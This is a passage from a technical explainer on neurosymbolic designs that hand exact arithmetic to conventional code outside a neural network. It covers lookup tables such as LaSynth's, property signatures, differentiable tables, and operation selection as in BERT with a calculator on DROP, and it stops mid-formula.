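# Separating Neural Representations from Symbolic Operations: Computing Exact Results Outside the Network

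## The parts of the design: learned representations, exact operations and what passes between them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training on examples sets these weights, whereas conventional code follows rules that a programmer wrote. Some systems combine the two, using a network to interpret an image or a sentence and conventional code to do the arithmetic, logic or search. They belong to a wider family called neurosymbolic AI, which *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines as methods that combine symbolic and subsymbolic techniques to learn from data and reason logically. One branch of this family keeps the exact operation outside the network. The network's output specifies what to compute, and a conventional program, the executor, computes it.

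### Representations and operations

A network encodes each input and each intermediate state as a vector of numbers, called a neural representation. In *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, Silver and Mitchell (2023) give the example of the word "airplane", which the network Word2Vec turns into 300 numbers. The meaning lies in the whole pattern of numbers, and a slightly different vector stands for a slightly different thing.

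Symbols are discrete, so a digit is either a 7 or it isn't. *Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, 2020) contrasts symbolic systems, where each concept has its own identifier, with networks, which typically use continuous values spread over a vector. A symbolic operation applies explicit rules to discrete symbols, for example to add two integers or check a logical formula. The schoolbook rule for addition (add a column, write the last digit, carry the rest) fits into a few lines of code and works for integers of any length that the computer's memory can hold.

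In training from labels, a network learns from examples that come with correct answers. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error, which is the gap between the network's output and the correct answer. The gradient guides these adjustments by giving, for each weight, the rate at which the error would change if that weight changed slightly. A network generalises beyond its training range when it produces correct outputs for inputs that are larger, longer or differently combined than any in the training examples.

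### Adding two photographed numbers

Suppose a system must add two numbers shown in pictures. End-to-end learning trains a single differentiable system, meaning that gradients can flow from the final answer back to the raw input, and the system learns addition along with everything else. Hoshen and Peleg (2015), in *Visual Learning of Arithmetic Operations*, did this with a small network that took two pictures of seven-digit numbers in a standard font and drew a picture of the result. After training on 150,000 examples, without being told what a digit was, the network got 1.9% of the digits wrong on new sums. That is impressive for three hidden layers of 256 units, but if these errors were independent, about one seven-digit answer in eight would contain a wrong digit.

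The same method failed on multiplication, where the digit error was 71.5% even with five hidden layers, and on addition in Roman numerals, where it was 74.3%. Hoshen and Peleg then removed the visual part of the problem by giving the network each numeral as a code in which a single 1 marked which character it was. The digit error fell to 0.7% for Roman addition but only to 37.6% for multiplication. Separating reading from calculation was therefore enough for Roman addition, but multiplication also needed a better way of calculating.

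Bloice, Roth and Holzinger (2019), in *Performing Arithmetic Using a Neural Network Trained on Digit Permutation Pairs*, show the approximation more directly, because their network output a decimal number. They trained it on images of two handwritten digits side by side, labelled only with their sum, and covering 90 of the 100 possible pairs. On pairs left out of training, it gave 5.99666 for 5 + 1 and 11.1652 for 2 + 9. Rounded to the nearest integer, its outputs were correct 70.9% of the time on average. Bloice and colleagues suspect that the errors came more from misread digits than from faulty addition. But accuracy ranged from 43% to 92% depending on which ten pairs they held out. The handwriting always came from the same pool, so the unfamiliar combinations probably mattered as well.

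The hybrid version of the task uses a reader network followed by a calculator. The reader has ten outputs, one for each digit, and the calculator adds the digits it identifies. A network that classifies the sum of two digits directly needs 19 outputs, for the totals 0 to 18, as in one variant described in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026). For seven-digit numbers, a direct classifier would need almost 20 million outputs, while the reader would still need ten, applied to one digit at a time.

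The hybrid can still make errors, but they come from misreading digits rather than from the arithmetic. A reader that misjudged 1% of digits would get all fourteen digits of two seven-digit numbers right only about 87% of the time, which is no better than Hoshen and Peleg's network. However, the same reader would work for multiplication with no loss of accuracy, and any improvement in reading would carry over to every operation the calculator performs.

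Sums of handwritten digits have since become a standard test. In the usual version, the training data give only the sum, not the individual digits, so the system must use the sums to learn grounding, the link between an image and the symbol it stands for. *Convex and Bilevel Optimization for Neuro-Symbolic Inference and Learning* (2024) traces this version to 2018 work by Manhaeve and colleagues. Their system, DeepProbLog, is given the addition program, whereas the network described in *Efficient Learning of Discrete-Continuous Computation Graphs* (2023) also learns addition from data.

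### Why a trained network only approximates

Part of the explanation is geometric. Many networks use units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a network computes a function made of straight pieces. A straight piece can touch a curved target at a few points but must miss it elsewhere. If the piece joins two points on the curve a distance *h* apart, the largest gap is of the order of *h*² × max|*f*″| / 8, where *f*″ measures how sharply the target *f* bends. Rocha and colleagues fitted *x*² with a network of twelve such units. Increasing the training points from 5 to 150 cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly because the extra data helped training place the corners between pieces better. Outside the training data, the last straight piece continues indefinitely while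 *x*² bends away from it.

This argument should not apply to addition, since *a* + *b* is linear. Rocha and colleagues make this point, citing a proof by Xu and colleagues that networks of this type learn linear targets when the training data are varied enough. In practice the result depends heavily on the set-up. In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained networks to compute *a* + *b*, where both quantities were sums of parts of a list of numbers. They scored the error on a scale where 0 was perfect and 100 matched an untrained network. Their best standard network scored 0.2 inside the training range and 42.6 outside it, while a purely linear model scored 0.0 in both. They also trained small networks to reproduce numbers between −5 and 5, and the error rose steeply outside that range.

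So a network may be able to represent the exact operation even if training never finds it. The training examples alone cannot determine the operation. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) points out that infinitely many processes agree on any finite training window, to any chosen tolerance, and disagree outside it. A programmer who writes `a + b` chooses one of those processes in advance. This helps when the choice is right, and the hybrid's good performance on large numbers therefore comes from the programmer's knowledge, not from the data.

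### Three design choices

The reader with a calculator illustrates only one way to divide the work. Designs differ in what the network passes to the operation, when the operation runs, and what it returns. The interface is the agreed format for these exchanges.

The simplest thing to hand over is an index, a number that picks one item from a list: this image is digit 5, or this step calls for operation 3. An index is easy for the executor to use but discards all doubt. The network can pass probabilities instead. Suppose it gives the first image a 0.7 chance of being a 5 and a 0.3 chance of being an 8, and is certain that the second is a 3. The total is then 8 with probability 0.7 and 11 with probability 0.3. In general, if the two readings are independent, the probability of a total *s* is

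P(*s*) = Σ p₁(*a*) × p₂(*b*), taken over all pairs with *a* + *b* = *s*.

The choice affects training too. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves the chosen index unchanged, so the gradient through it is zero. But the probability of the correct total changes smoothly with the weights, so a label on the total can be used to train the reader. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, a news feature in Communications of the ACM, the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun says that the training algorithm basically requires every module to be differentiable. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) treat the stronger claim, that the symbolic component itself must be differentiable, as a misconception. Training needs gradients for the network's weights, and several methods obtain them while using the symbolic code as a black box.

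A network that produces text can output something richer, such as a program or a formal problem for a solver. A solver is an executor that searches for an answer satisfying a set of formally stated constraints. Richer interfaces let one network use many operations, but also give it more ways to state the wrong problem.

Whether the network can use an operation's result depends on when the operation runs. An operation that runs before the network's pass (its computation from input to output) can inform the whole pass, but it cannot depend on anything the network computes. One that runs during the pass can use what the network has computed so far and inform the rest. If the operation runs afterwards, as in the photograph example, the network can't use the result or introduce errors into it.

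The result may come back as an input feature, as a vector for later layers, as text, or as a verdict that accepts or rejects a proposal. Some common combinations are these:

| Design | Network hands over | Operation runs | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-computed table of operations and results | Nothing | Before the pass | Input features |
| Reader with calculator | Digit indices or probabilities | After the pass | The final answer, sent to the user |
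| Choice from a fixed set of operations | Index of an operation and its operands | During the computation | A number or vector for the next step |
| Program or formal problem | Code or constraints | Between stretches of generated text, or after them | Text |
| Checker | A proposed step or answer | After each proposal | A verdict, sometimes with an error message |

### A short history

*Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2017) calls the 1943 model of McCulloch and Pitts, whose artificial neurons computed true-or-false functions, arguably the first neural-symbolic system. Research on neural networks and research on symbolic systems then grew apart. *A Survey on Neural-symbolic Learning Systems* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) traces the symbolic research from a program by Newell and Simon that proved 38 mathematical theorems in 1956 to expert systems,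 which relied on specialist knowledge that was hard to acquire in sufficient quantity. The survey dates explicit hybrids of networks and symbolic systems to the 1990s.

Much of the early work aimed to translate between neural networks and symbols. Besold and colleagues describe a cycle in which researchers write background knowledge into a network, train it on further examples, run it to draw conclusions, and extract symbolic rules from the result, so the reasoning takes place inside the network. By 2020, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb were comparing this with another option, in which the network interacts with a separate symbolic system, and they thought this might be the best option in practice. Their example was the sum of two handwritten digits. They argued that someone who knows a network is computing a sum would probably prefer the calculation to be precise and to hold for any value, which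 is easy to achieve with symbols.

The computer scientist Henry Kautz's taxonomy has six types, ranging from standard deep learning to full symbolic reasoning inside a network. Most of the designs in the table above fall near the middle of that range. AlphaGo, the Go program that coupled networks to a symbolic search over moves, is Type 2, and DeepProbLog is Type 3. The separation has critics. In the Communications of the ACM feature, LeCun rejects any built-in mechanism for symbols, and Asim Munawar of IBM objects to keeping neural and symbolic systems distinct.

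Earlier hybrids needed people to write the symbolic input for each task. Language models, which are networks that generate text piece by piece, removed this need. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (2025) cites systems such as Logic-LM, in which a language model translates a question in ordinary language into symbolic language and a symbolic reasoner solves it.

### Why the question remains open

Tool calls are now routine, and Marra and colleagues assume that search, solvers and proof checkers are central to current frontier models. The arithmetic results give some support both to the view that hybrids have proved to be the better design and to the view that networks have become good enough to do without such tools.

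In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) essentially ran the photograph example on recent models, presenting the same multiplication problems as text, images and audio. The models were more than 99% correct on matched perception checks, even where their products were often wrong. Most models fell to 50% accuracy at about the difficulty of multiplying two four-digit numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed above 50% until roughly ten digits by ten, but it generated at least ten times as much text as the others.

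Later models can handle much longer arithmetic. In October 2026, Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, set 220 problems, with sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers of up to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 217 correctly, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 216 and Gemini 4 Argon 207. All three got every product right and made mistakes only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. The claim that networks cannot do long arithmetic is therefore no longer a credible argument for a calculator. The better argument is the need for assurance that each answer is correct. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers looked just like its correct ones, and a high score on a sample does not guarantee that the next sum will be right.

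An executor gives that guarantee only for the operation itself. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested 2025 models on sums of up to 100 digits. The one model that could run code did far better than the others, but it still made mistakes, in some cases because it had not called the tool and in others because it had copied the tool's answer incorrectly.

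## Operations computed in advance and given to the network as a table

Before the network runs, ordinary code computes every operation the network might need and lists each one in a table with its inputs and result. The network receives the table as part of its input and only has to find the right row. A network that calls a calculator can fail to make the call or copy the result wrongly, and a pre-computed table avoids both problems.

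The clearest example is LaSynth, from *Latent Execution for Neural Program Synthesis* (Chen, Song and Tian, 2021). It writes short programs in the language C from five examples, each pairing a list of integers with the list the program should turn it into. The programs use addition, subtraction, loops and conditions, and are at most 256 tokens long (tokens are the names, numbers and symbols that make up code). Every number in the example lists is one of the nine integers from −4 to 4, so a complete table is small.

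### How LaSynth uses its table

For each constant *C* from −4 to 4, the table covers two operations, *O* = *C* + *I* and *O* = *C* − *I*, where *I* is the input value and *O* the output value. The code that builds the table tries every *I* from −4 to 4 and keeps a row only if *O* is also in that range. For example, when *C* is 4, the valid inputs for addition are −4 to 0. Each operation has 9 + 2 × (8 + 7 + 6 + 5) = 61 valid rows, for a total of 122.

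Every input-output pair matches one or two rows. The pair (1, 3) matches both *O* = 2 + *I* and *O* = 4 − *I*. The pair (2, 4) matches only *O* = 2 + *I*, because the subtraction form would need a constant of 6. Someone who saw both pairs would conclude that the program adds 2.

LaSynth generates its program one token at a time and consults the table before each token:

1. The network condenses the input list and the output list into two vectors, *s*ᴵ and *s*ᴼ, which emphasise the list elements that matter for the next token.
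2. It compares *s*ᴵ with a learned vector for the input value in each row, which gives every row a weight *w*ᴵ. It compares *s*ᴼ with the output values in the same way to get *w*ᴼ. These are attention weights: they add up to 1 over the table and are larger where the match is closer.
3. It multiplies the two weights and rescales the products to add up to 1, so P(row) ∝ *w*ᴵ × *w*ᴼ.
4. Each operation also has a learned vector, *E*. The network averages these vectors using the row probabilities, Σ P(row) × *E*(operation), and uses the result as one of the inputs for choosing the next token.

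If the attention is perfect and the pair is (1, 3), the sixteen rows with an input of 1 each receive 1/16 of the input weight, and the twelve rows with an output of 3 each receive 1/12 of the output weight. Only two rows belong to both groups, so each ends up with probability 1/2, and the averaged vector lies halfway between the vectors for *O* = 2 + *I* and *O* = 4 − *I*. For (2, 4), a single row gets all the probability. Multiplying the input and output weights works as a logical "and", and the network arrives at the constant 2 without subtracting.

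LaSynth computes one such vector for each of the five examples. It then merges them, along with the list summaries, by applying a learned layer and keeping the largest value in each position. Although the arithmetic in the table is exact, this step does not require an operation to fit all the examples. The network must learn from training that (2, 4) rules out *O* = 4 − *I*, so its inference from the table is inexact.

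An additional loss, or error term, trains the lookup. At the first step, no code has changed the list yet, so the examples determine which rows have the right input value and which have the right output value. The loss penalises attention to other rows. It does not label the operation, which follows from the product of the two weights.

Later lookups need the current values in the list, but LaSynth cannot run half-written C code to find them because it does not compile. Instead, a learned executor estimates them. This second recurrent network (one that carries a state from step to step) gives each list position a probability for each of the nine values. Training compares only its final estimate with the true output. If the code so far has turned a 1 into a 2 and the target is 3, the next lookup should use the pair (2, 3), which matches only *O* = 1 + *I*. If the executor's estimate is wrong,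 the network looks up the wrong pair, even though the table itself is correct.

### How much the table contributed

Chen and colleagues trained the system on 500,000 random programs and tested it on 1,000 others. They counted an answer as correct if the program fitted the five given examples and five more that the system had not seen. They also removed parts of the system one at a time and trained two earlier designs for comparison:

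| Version | Correct programs |
|---|---|
| Full LaSynth | 55.2% |
| Without the table | 53.7% |
| Without attention to the code already written | 53.5% |
| Executor applied only to the finished program, as a training signal | 42.9% |
| Without the executor | 38.6% |
| RobustFill, an earlier network without the table, the executor or attention to its own code | 37.6% |
| Property signatures | 34.5% |

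The executor accounts for 16.6 points and the table for 1.5, or 15 programs out of 1,000. The sampling error on a single accuracy near 55% is about 1.6 points. Because both versions faced the same programs, a fairer test would use only the programs that one version solved and the other didn't. A net gain of 15 would be significant at the 5% level only if there were fewer than about 60 such programs. Chen and colleagues report only one accuracy for each version, so the table's true effect could be zero or perhaps twice as large as measured.

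Even if the gain is real, the arithmetic in the table may not have caused it. Removing the table presumably also removed the additional loss, which could by itself improve how the network reads the lists. The comparison doesn't include a version with the same attention and loss but scrambled results in the rows, which would distinguish between the two explanations.

The table could also add little. Its 122 rows are the same for every task, so a network could store them in its weights, and 500,000 programs give it many chances to learn sums of nine small numbers. The table also doesn't cover everything the programs do. In one task that Chen and colleagues print, the third element of the input is 1 in two examples and −4, 3 and 4 in the others, and it is always 3 in the output. The pair (1, 3) is again consistent with adding 2 or subtracting from 4, but the correct program writes 3 into that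 position, an operation with no row in the table.

The result shows only that an exact table added little, if anything, in a domain with nine values and abundant training data. A table should help more when data are scarce, and the test without the table used the full training set, where there was least to gain. Accuracy depended heavily on the amount of data. Chen and colleagues used the trained system to replace the random training programs with its own versions, often shorter, wherever those gave the right outputs. With a tenth of the training set, accuracy was 11.9% on the original programs and 39.6% on the rewritten ones. With the full set, two rounds of rewriting raised it only from 55.2% to 56.5%.

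### True-or-false facts as input

Property signatures are another way to give a network the results of ordinary code. In *Learning to Represent Programs with Property Signatures*, Odena and Sutton (2020) define a property as a small program that checks one fact about an input and its output, such as whether two lists have the same length. Over a set of examples, each property is always true, always false or mixed. The network receives these values instead of the raw data. Many properties do not depend on the size of the numbers, so this method needs no fixed range of numbers.

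In Odena and Sutton's test, a network used the signatures to predict which of 86 library functions a program would need, and a conventional search then looked for the program. In runs of 100,000 seconds, the search solved an average of 73 of 185 tasks with the signatures and 28 without them.

The 34.5% in the LaSynth comparison comes from a different use of the idea. Chen and colleagues replaced the thousands of original properties with questions such as "is *O* equal to 2 + *I*?", asked about each list element separately. A network then wrote the program without a search. These questions cover the same operations as LaSynth's table, but the result was 3.1 points below RobustFill, which read the raw lists.

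A likely reason is that the table loses information. The pairs (2, 4) and (−4, −2) both satisfy *O* = 2 + *I* and none of the other questions, so the network cannot tell them apart. Writing a 3 over a −4 also looks the same as writing a 2 over a −3, since both satisfy only *O* = −1 − *I*. LaSynth avoids this problem by giving the network the lists as well as the table, so it is safer to add pre-computed facts to the input than to replace the input with them.

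### Learned and real execution

The learned executor produced the largest gain in the C experiment. Learned execution can be compared directly with real execution in Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid, because an interpreter can run unfinished Karel programs. This test does not use the arithmetic table. On 2,500 test programs, Chen and colleagues report 83.68% for LaSynth with learned execution, 86.04% for a system that used the real interpreter, and 77.12% for an earlier network that used neither.

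Learned execution therefore achieved almost three-quarters of the interpreter's improvement, although some of that may come from other differences between LaSynth and the earlier network. The interpreter still led by 2.36 points, or 59 programs. *Execution-Guided Neural Program Synthesis* (Chen, Liu and Song, 2019) introduced the interpreter-based method and reached more than 90% on Karel by also combining several trained synthesizers. Exact results are the better input where unfinished code can run, but a learned executor is useful for languages such as C, where unfinished code cannot run.

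### What a table saves and what it costs

A table simplifies training because the operation happens before the network runs. Gradients have to reach the attention weights and the learned vectors, but not the addition, so any code can fill the table, including code that calls a solver or queries a database. The network's task is also easier, since it only has to recognise a 1 and a 3 to find their row. A network that recognises all nine values can use every row, including rows it rarely needed in training. Some reading-comprehension systems similarly list sums and differences of the numbers in a passage as candidate answers.

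The main limitation, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the set of values must be finite. For integers from −*n* to *n*, their layout needs 6*n*² + 6*n* + 2 rows. That is 122 rows for *n* = 4, 60,602 for *n* = 100 and just over six million for *n* = 1,000. LaSynth computes attention over the whole table before every token, so a larger table would increase both running time and memory use. Each new value also needs its own learned vector, so it must appear in training often enough for the network to learn one.

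Tables for operations on fixed-width numbers in computer hardware grow in the same way. *NetFC* (2021), which concerns arithmetic on programmable network switches, points out that a full table for two 16-bit numbers needs 2¹⁶ × 2¹⁶ entries, or about 4.3 billion. It uses logarithms to replace the large table with small ones that take a single number each, which reduces the count to 2¹⁶ + 2¹⁶, or 131,072. The tables can be smaller because part of the calculation moves back to run time, when simple integer arithmetic combines the lookups.

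Sequences of steps are harder to tabulate than large numbers. LaSynth's table contains 18 operations, which come in two forms with nine constants each. These operations can form 324 sequences of two, 5,832 of three and almost 1.9 million of five. Many of these sequences are equivalent when they act on a single number, but loops, conditions and changes to different list positions multiply the possibilities again. LaSynth therefore tabulates only single steps and relies on the learned executor to connect them. The table is exact only for individual steps, and errors can build up in the executor's estimates.

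### Lookup tables that pass gradients

LaSynth uses its table in reverse, to find the operation that connects an input to an output. A table can also work forwards, giving the result of an operation on two operands, and gradients can be made to pass through this lookup.

Saldyt and Kambhampati (2024), in *Augmenting Language Models With Composable Differentiable Libraries*, represent each number as a vector with a single 1. With five possible values, 2 becomes 00100. Multiplying a table by this vector selects the row for 2, and multiplying by the vector for the other operand selects one entry in that row. In symbols, the result is

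*o*ₗ = Σ *T*ᵢⱼₖₗ *f*ᵢ *u*ⱼ *v*ₖ, taken over all *i*, *j* and *k*,

where *T* is the table, *f* selects the operation, and *u* and *v* select the operands. If the network is unsure, the vectors hold probabilities instead of a single 1, and for addition the lookup then amounts to the earlier formula for the sum of two photographed digits. A label on the final answer can therefore train the network to choose both the operands and the operation.

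The table needs *n* × *n* × *n* entries for each operation, because the result is also a vector of length *n*. This is about 2.1 million entries for 128 values and 16.8 million for 256. Saldyt and Kambhampati attached such tables to the one-billion-weight version of LLaMA 3.2, an open language model. The combined model was easy to train. Trained only on answers, it reached perfect accuracy within nine epochs (passes through the training data) with the 128-value calculator and within four with the 256-value one.

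Saldyt and Kambhampati also tried differentiable circuits, which build addition from logic gates that accept probabilities. A circuit takes little storage and works for numbers of any length, but gradients must pass through a long chain of gates. In a small network, the tables reached perfect accuracy in the first epoch, while the circuits were harder to train. They suggest training with a table and then replacing it with a circuit or an ordinary calculator that accepts the same inputs. The table's size would then matter only during training, and the finished system could handle numbers the table never covered if the network could still read them correctly.

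Long chains remained a problem. The same language model, with a built-in sorting program that ran on these tables, correctly sorted 36.5% of eight-character strings and 33.4% of twelve-character strings. Sorting often took hundreds of instructions, and each one added a layer for gradients to cross. But length was probably not the only cause. In a small network that computed Fibonacci-style sums, accuracy was 100% at 48 steps, the longest chain in the test, and only 46.4% at 32 steps with the smaller number range. The sorting program was exact, but it still needed the right input, and Saldyt and Kambhampati attribute the poor sorting results largely to the difficulty of extracting individual characters from the language model's tokens, which often contain several.

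### Small tables used repeatedly

Schoolbook addition avoids the growth in table size by working on one column at a time. Two digits and an incoming carry have 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations, so a 200-entry table is enough for numbers of any length. However, this method also needs a mechanism that moves along the columns and stores the carry.

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small networks as controllers that each read one cell of an unlimited grid at a time. Small learned tables, one set for each symbol, determine what the controller writes, where it moves and what state it carries forward. For decimal addition, the controller learned from 250 recordings of a correct procedure on numbers of at most three digits. The recordings showed every symbol read or written and every move, but not the procedure's internal state. The trained controllers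 were correct up to 5,000 digits, the limit of the test. Papazov and colleagues also extracted discrete tables from the controllers and proved these equivalent to the original procedures.

This design shows that a system can handle numbers larger than any value in its tables, although the controller learned its tables rather than being given them. LaSynth could in principle use a digit table this way if its network learned to move through a number and keep track of the carry. The controller in Papazov and colleagues' experiments learned to do this from step-by-step recordings, which are much more informative than LaSynth's input-output examples.

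Another way to keep a table small is to store less about each value. *Presynthesis* (Dong, Wu et al., 2026) does this for program search without a neural network. Before any task arrives, its system computes how every operation affects a simplified version of every input, such as the last two binary digits, and stores the results on disk. In one example, the task is to find, among 16 candidates, the program that turns 0001 into 0110 and 0010 into 1010. Checking only the last digit against the first pair leaves 12 candidates, and checking the last two digits leaves 2. The search then runs the remaining programs on the full values to find the right one, which shifts the number two places to the left and adds 2.

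More detail eliminates more programs but makes the stored structure larger. Dong and colleagues expect the system to run as a shared service, because loading that structure takes more memory than an ordinary synthesizer needs. Their versions for database queries, text and matrices all outperformed earlier methods. The exact check at the end makes the simplified table safe, because a program that matches only the last two digits cannot pass it.

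### Computing the table for each task

A table that covers every possible input contains many entries that a given task will never use. The alternative is to run operations on the task's actual inputs and give the network the results. Bottom-up program search suits this approach because it starts with the inputs and a few constants, applies each available operation to them, stores the resulting values, and combines those values into larger programs. These values form a table that grows during the search and contains only results computed for that task.

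*BUSTLE* (Odena, Shi and colleagues, 2020) added a network to such a search for spreadsheet-style text tasks. The system runs every program fragment and uses property signatures to compare its result with the target. For example, if a fragment produces "butter" and the target is "butterfly", one property records that the target begins with the result. A small network uses these properties to estimate whether the fragment belongs in the solution, and the search postpones fragments that look unpromising. The system solved 31 of 38 tasks within 30 seconds or 30 million candidates.

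Odena and colleagues also tested a network that looked at the examples once, before the search, and excluded the two operations it ranked least useful. Compared with a search without a network, this solved some tasks faster but solved no more tasks. Predictions based on new results during the search worked better, and computing the properties in ordinary code and running the network took only about 20% of the total time. On a second set of 89 tasks, however, hand-written rules for ranking fragments did slightly better than the network, and combining the two did best.

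The remaining obstacle is the number of fragments. Checking a candidate program takes little computation, but the number of programs grows exponentially with their size, so most synthesizers need some way to decide which to try first (*Narcissus*, 2026). *BUSTLE* tried about five million expressions per task on average. *CrossBeam* (Shi, Dai and colleagues, 2022) used the network to choose which stored values to combine, instead of ranking values after trying every combination. With a limit of 50,000 candidates, it solved 62% more tasks than *BUSTLE*. This comparison does not count the time spent running the network, and the search can now miss a solution because the network is not guaranteed to propose every combination.

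Language models can take the results of executed code as text. In *Execution Guided Line-by-Line Code Generation*, Lavon, Katz and Wolf (2025) had a model draft several possible continuations of a program before each new line. Their system ran the drafts on the task's test cases and put the traces, which list the value of each variable step by step, into the prompt before the model wrote the line. With the open model DeepSeek-V3-0324, the system solved 96.6% of MBPP, a set of short Python problems, compared with 94.2% for the best earlier method. It solved 58.18% of CodeContests, a set of competition problems.

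These scores reflect repeated attempts as well as the traces, because the system tried many settings for each task and returned the first program that passed. But the method does not restrict values to a fixed range or require a table built in advance. It needs only test inputs and drafts that run. When a draft was incomplete, Lavon and colleagues cut it back or patched it until it was valid Python.

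## Networks that choose an operation and its operands from a fixed set

The network picks an operation from a list and indicates its operands, the numbers it applies to. Ordinary code then computes the result, so "subtract" is one item on the list whether the numbers have two digits or seven. A pre-computed table, by contrast, grows with the range of numbers because it must contain every result the network might need.

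The choice can be hard, meaning the system runs only the selected operation, or soft, meaning it runs every operation on the list and averages the results, weighted by the network's probabilities. The averaging lets gradients reach those probabilities.

### Scoring every possible calculation

*Giving BERT a Calculator* (Andor, He and colleagues, 2019) adds a few operations to BERT, a network that turns each token of a text into a vector reflecting its context. The model selects a single operation and its operands instead of blending several. The paper tests it on DROP, a set of questions about passages of text, many of which require counting, adding or subtracting. For example, one passage gives the numbers of foreign residents in Bangkok, including 55,893 Chinese and 48,341 European nationals. The question asks how many more Chinese than European nationals there are, and the answer, 7,552,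 does not appear in the passage.

A derivation is one candidate way of producing an answer. It can be a fixed answer (yes, no, unknown or a digit from 0 to 9), a stretch of text copied from the passage, or a calculation on numbers in the passage. The system chooses among derivations in five steps:

1. Simple rules find the numbers in the passage. BERT reads the question and passage together and produces a vector for every token.
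2. For each pair of numbers *i* and *j*, a small network combines their vectors into one: *h* = MLP(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ, *h*ᵢ ∘ *h*ⱼ). The last term multiplies the two vectors element by element.
3. Each operation has a learned vector *w*. The score of a derivation *d* is the dot product ρ(*d*) = *w* · *h*.
4. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1: P(*d*) = exp ρ(*d*) / Σ exp ρ(*d*′), with the sum taken over all derivations *d*′.
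5. Ordinary code executes the derivation with the highest score.

The part of the Bangkok passage that Andor and colleagues print contains six numbers, which allow 15 sums and 30 differences. The correct derivation, Diff(55893, 48341), must outscore all the others, as well as the copied text and the fixed answers. To do so, the pair's vector has to reflect that the first number counts Chinese nationals and that "from Europe" in the passage matches "European nationals" in the question. The code then computes 55,893 − 48,341 = 7,552. The network cannot miscopy the operands because it only points to their places in the text.

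The best earlier system, NAQANet, separately labelled each number in the passage as plus, minus or zero, then added the signed numbers. For the Bangkok question, it labelled 55,893 as minus and every other number as zero, so it answered −55,893. Scoring whole derivations prevents this mistake because a difference always has two operands.

Longer calculations create too many candidates to score. Andor and colleagues estimate that a passage with about 100 numbers allows millions of three-number sums, and that a passage has about 10,000 possible stretches of text, which form roughly 100 million pairs. Their system therefore builds longer derivations from only the 128 highest-scoring two-number sums and the 128 highest-scoring stretches. That leaves at most 12,800 three-number sums for 100 numbers, but the system loses a correct derivation if its first part falls outside the top 128. During training,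 the shortlist contained the necessary parts 80–90% of the time after one pass through the data, and 95–98% of the time later.

### Learning the choice from answers

DROP supplies answers but not the calculations behind them. Before training, Andor and colleagues therefore ran the derivations in code and recorded which ones produced the correct answer. The loss adds up the probabilities of all of these:

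*J* = −log Σ P(*d*\*), taken over every derivation *d*\* that gives the correct answer.

The code has already done the arithmetic, as with LaSynth's table, so gradients pass through the scores but not through the arithmetic. Andor and colleagues skipped examples that no derivation could answer and used at most 64 derivations for each of the others. This limit affected only 1.3% of training examples.

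Of the answers that could be derived at all, 36% had two or more matching derivations. An answer of 4, for instance, might be the fixed answer 4 or the difference between a 7 and a 3 in the passage. The loss is low if the total probability of the matching derivations is high, however it is divided among them. At the start of training, the uncertainty among matching derivations was 2.5 bits, or about six equally likely options. After four passes through the data it was below 0.2 bits, so the network nearly always gave one of them most of the probability.

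Andor and colleagues interpret this as the network resolving the ambiguity, but the loss would push it towards one derivation in any case. If two matching derivations have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the gradient raises their scores in the ratio 3 to 2, so an early lead tends to grow. A better reason to hope the network will favour the right derivation is that the right kind of calculation recurs across questions, while accidental matches vary. Even so, the loss counts a right answer as fully correct even when the network reached it with the wrong symbols.

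### What each operation added

Andor and colleagues added operations one at a time. They also computed a ceiling for each list, the score that perfect selection would achieve. The figures are percentages of answers in the development set that matched exactly:

| System | Ceiling | Score |
|---|---|---|
| NAQANet | – | 46.75 |
| BERT with fixed answers, copied text, sums and differences | 80.03 | 66.50 |
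| Plus 100 − *x* | 88.75 | 75.52 |
| Plus sums of three numbers | 90.16 | 76.70 |
| Plus pairs of text stretches | 93.01 | 76.95 |

Andor and colleagues replaced NAQANet's text-reading network with BERT when they added the calculator, so the first gain, from 46.75 to 66.50, does not isolate the calculator's effect. The later rows are better evidence because they all use BERT. Adding 100 − *x* raised the ceiling by 8.7 points and the score by 9.0. Many DROP questions give a percentage and ask for the remainder, such as the share of the population that does not live in Bangkok (100 − 12.6 = 87.4). Ordinary subtraction could not answer these, because the operands had to come from the passage and 100 usually wasn't there. Accuracy on questions with numerical answers, 62% of the total, rose from 65.8% to 80.3%, which accounts for the whole 9.0-point gain.

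Some operations helped less. Adding pairs of text stretches raised the ceiling by 2.9 points but the score by only 0.25. Single stretches outnumbered pairs by 11 to 1, and the network chose pairs too rarely. With the full list of operations, 7% of questions had no derivation that gave the right answer, and the network failed on another 16% that it could have answered. Wrong choices therefore caused more than twice as many errors as missing operations.

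The same system could learn new operations from few examples. Andor and colleagues used 562 one-step arithmetic word problems, about half of which need multiplication or division. They trained on roughly 450 at a time and tested on the rest. With only the original operations, the system solved 48.6%, close to the most it could solve without multiplication and division. Adding those two operations raised this to 74.0%, and training on DROP as well raised it to 83.2%. DROP contains no multiplication or division, so the second gain presumably came from better reading. The best earlier system, which used hand-written rules, scored 80.1%. Results varied by about six points between test groups, so the 3.1-point lead over that system is uncertain.

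### Blending operations inside the network

Andor and colleagues could enumerate derivations because each question needed one short calculation with a known answer. In a longer computation, the correct result of an intermediate step is often unknown. A soft choice doesn't require it. The network computes

*y* = Σ πₖ *A*ₖ(*u*, *v*),

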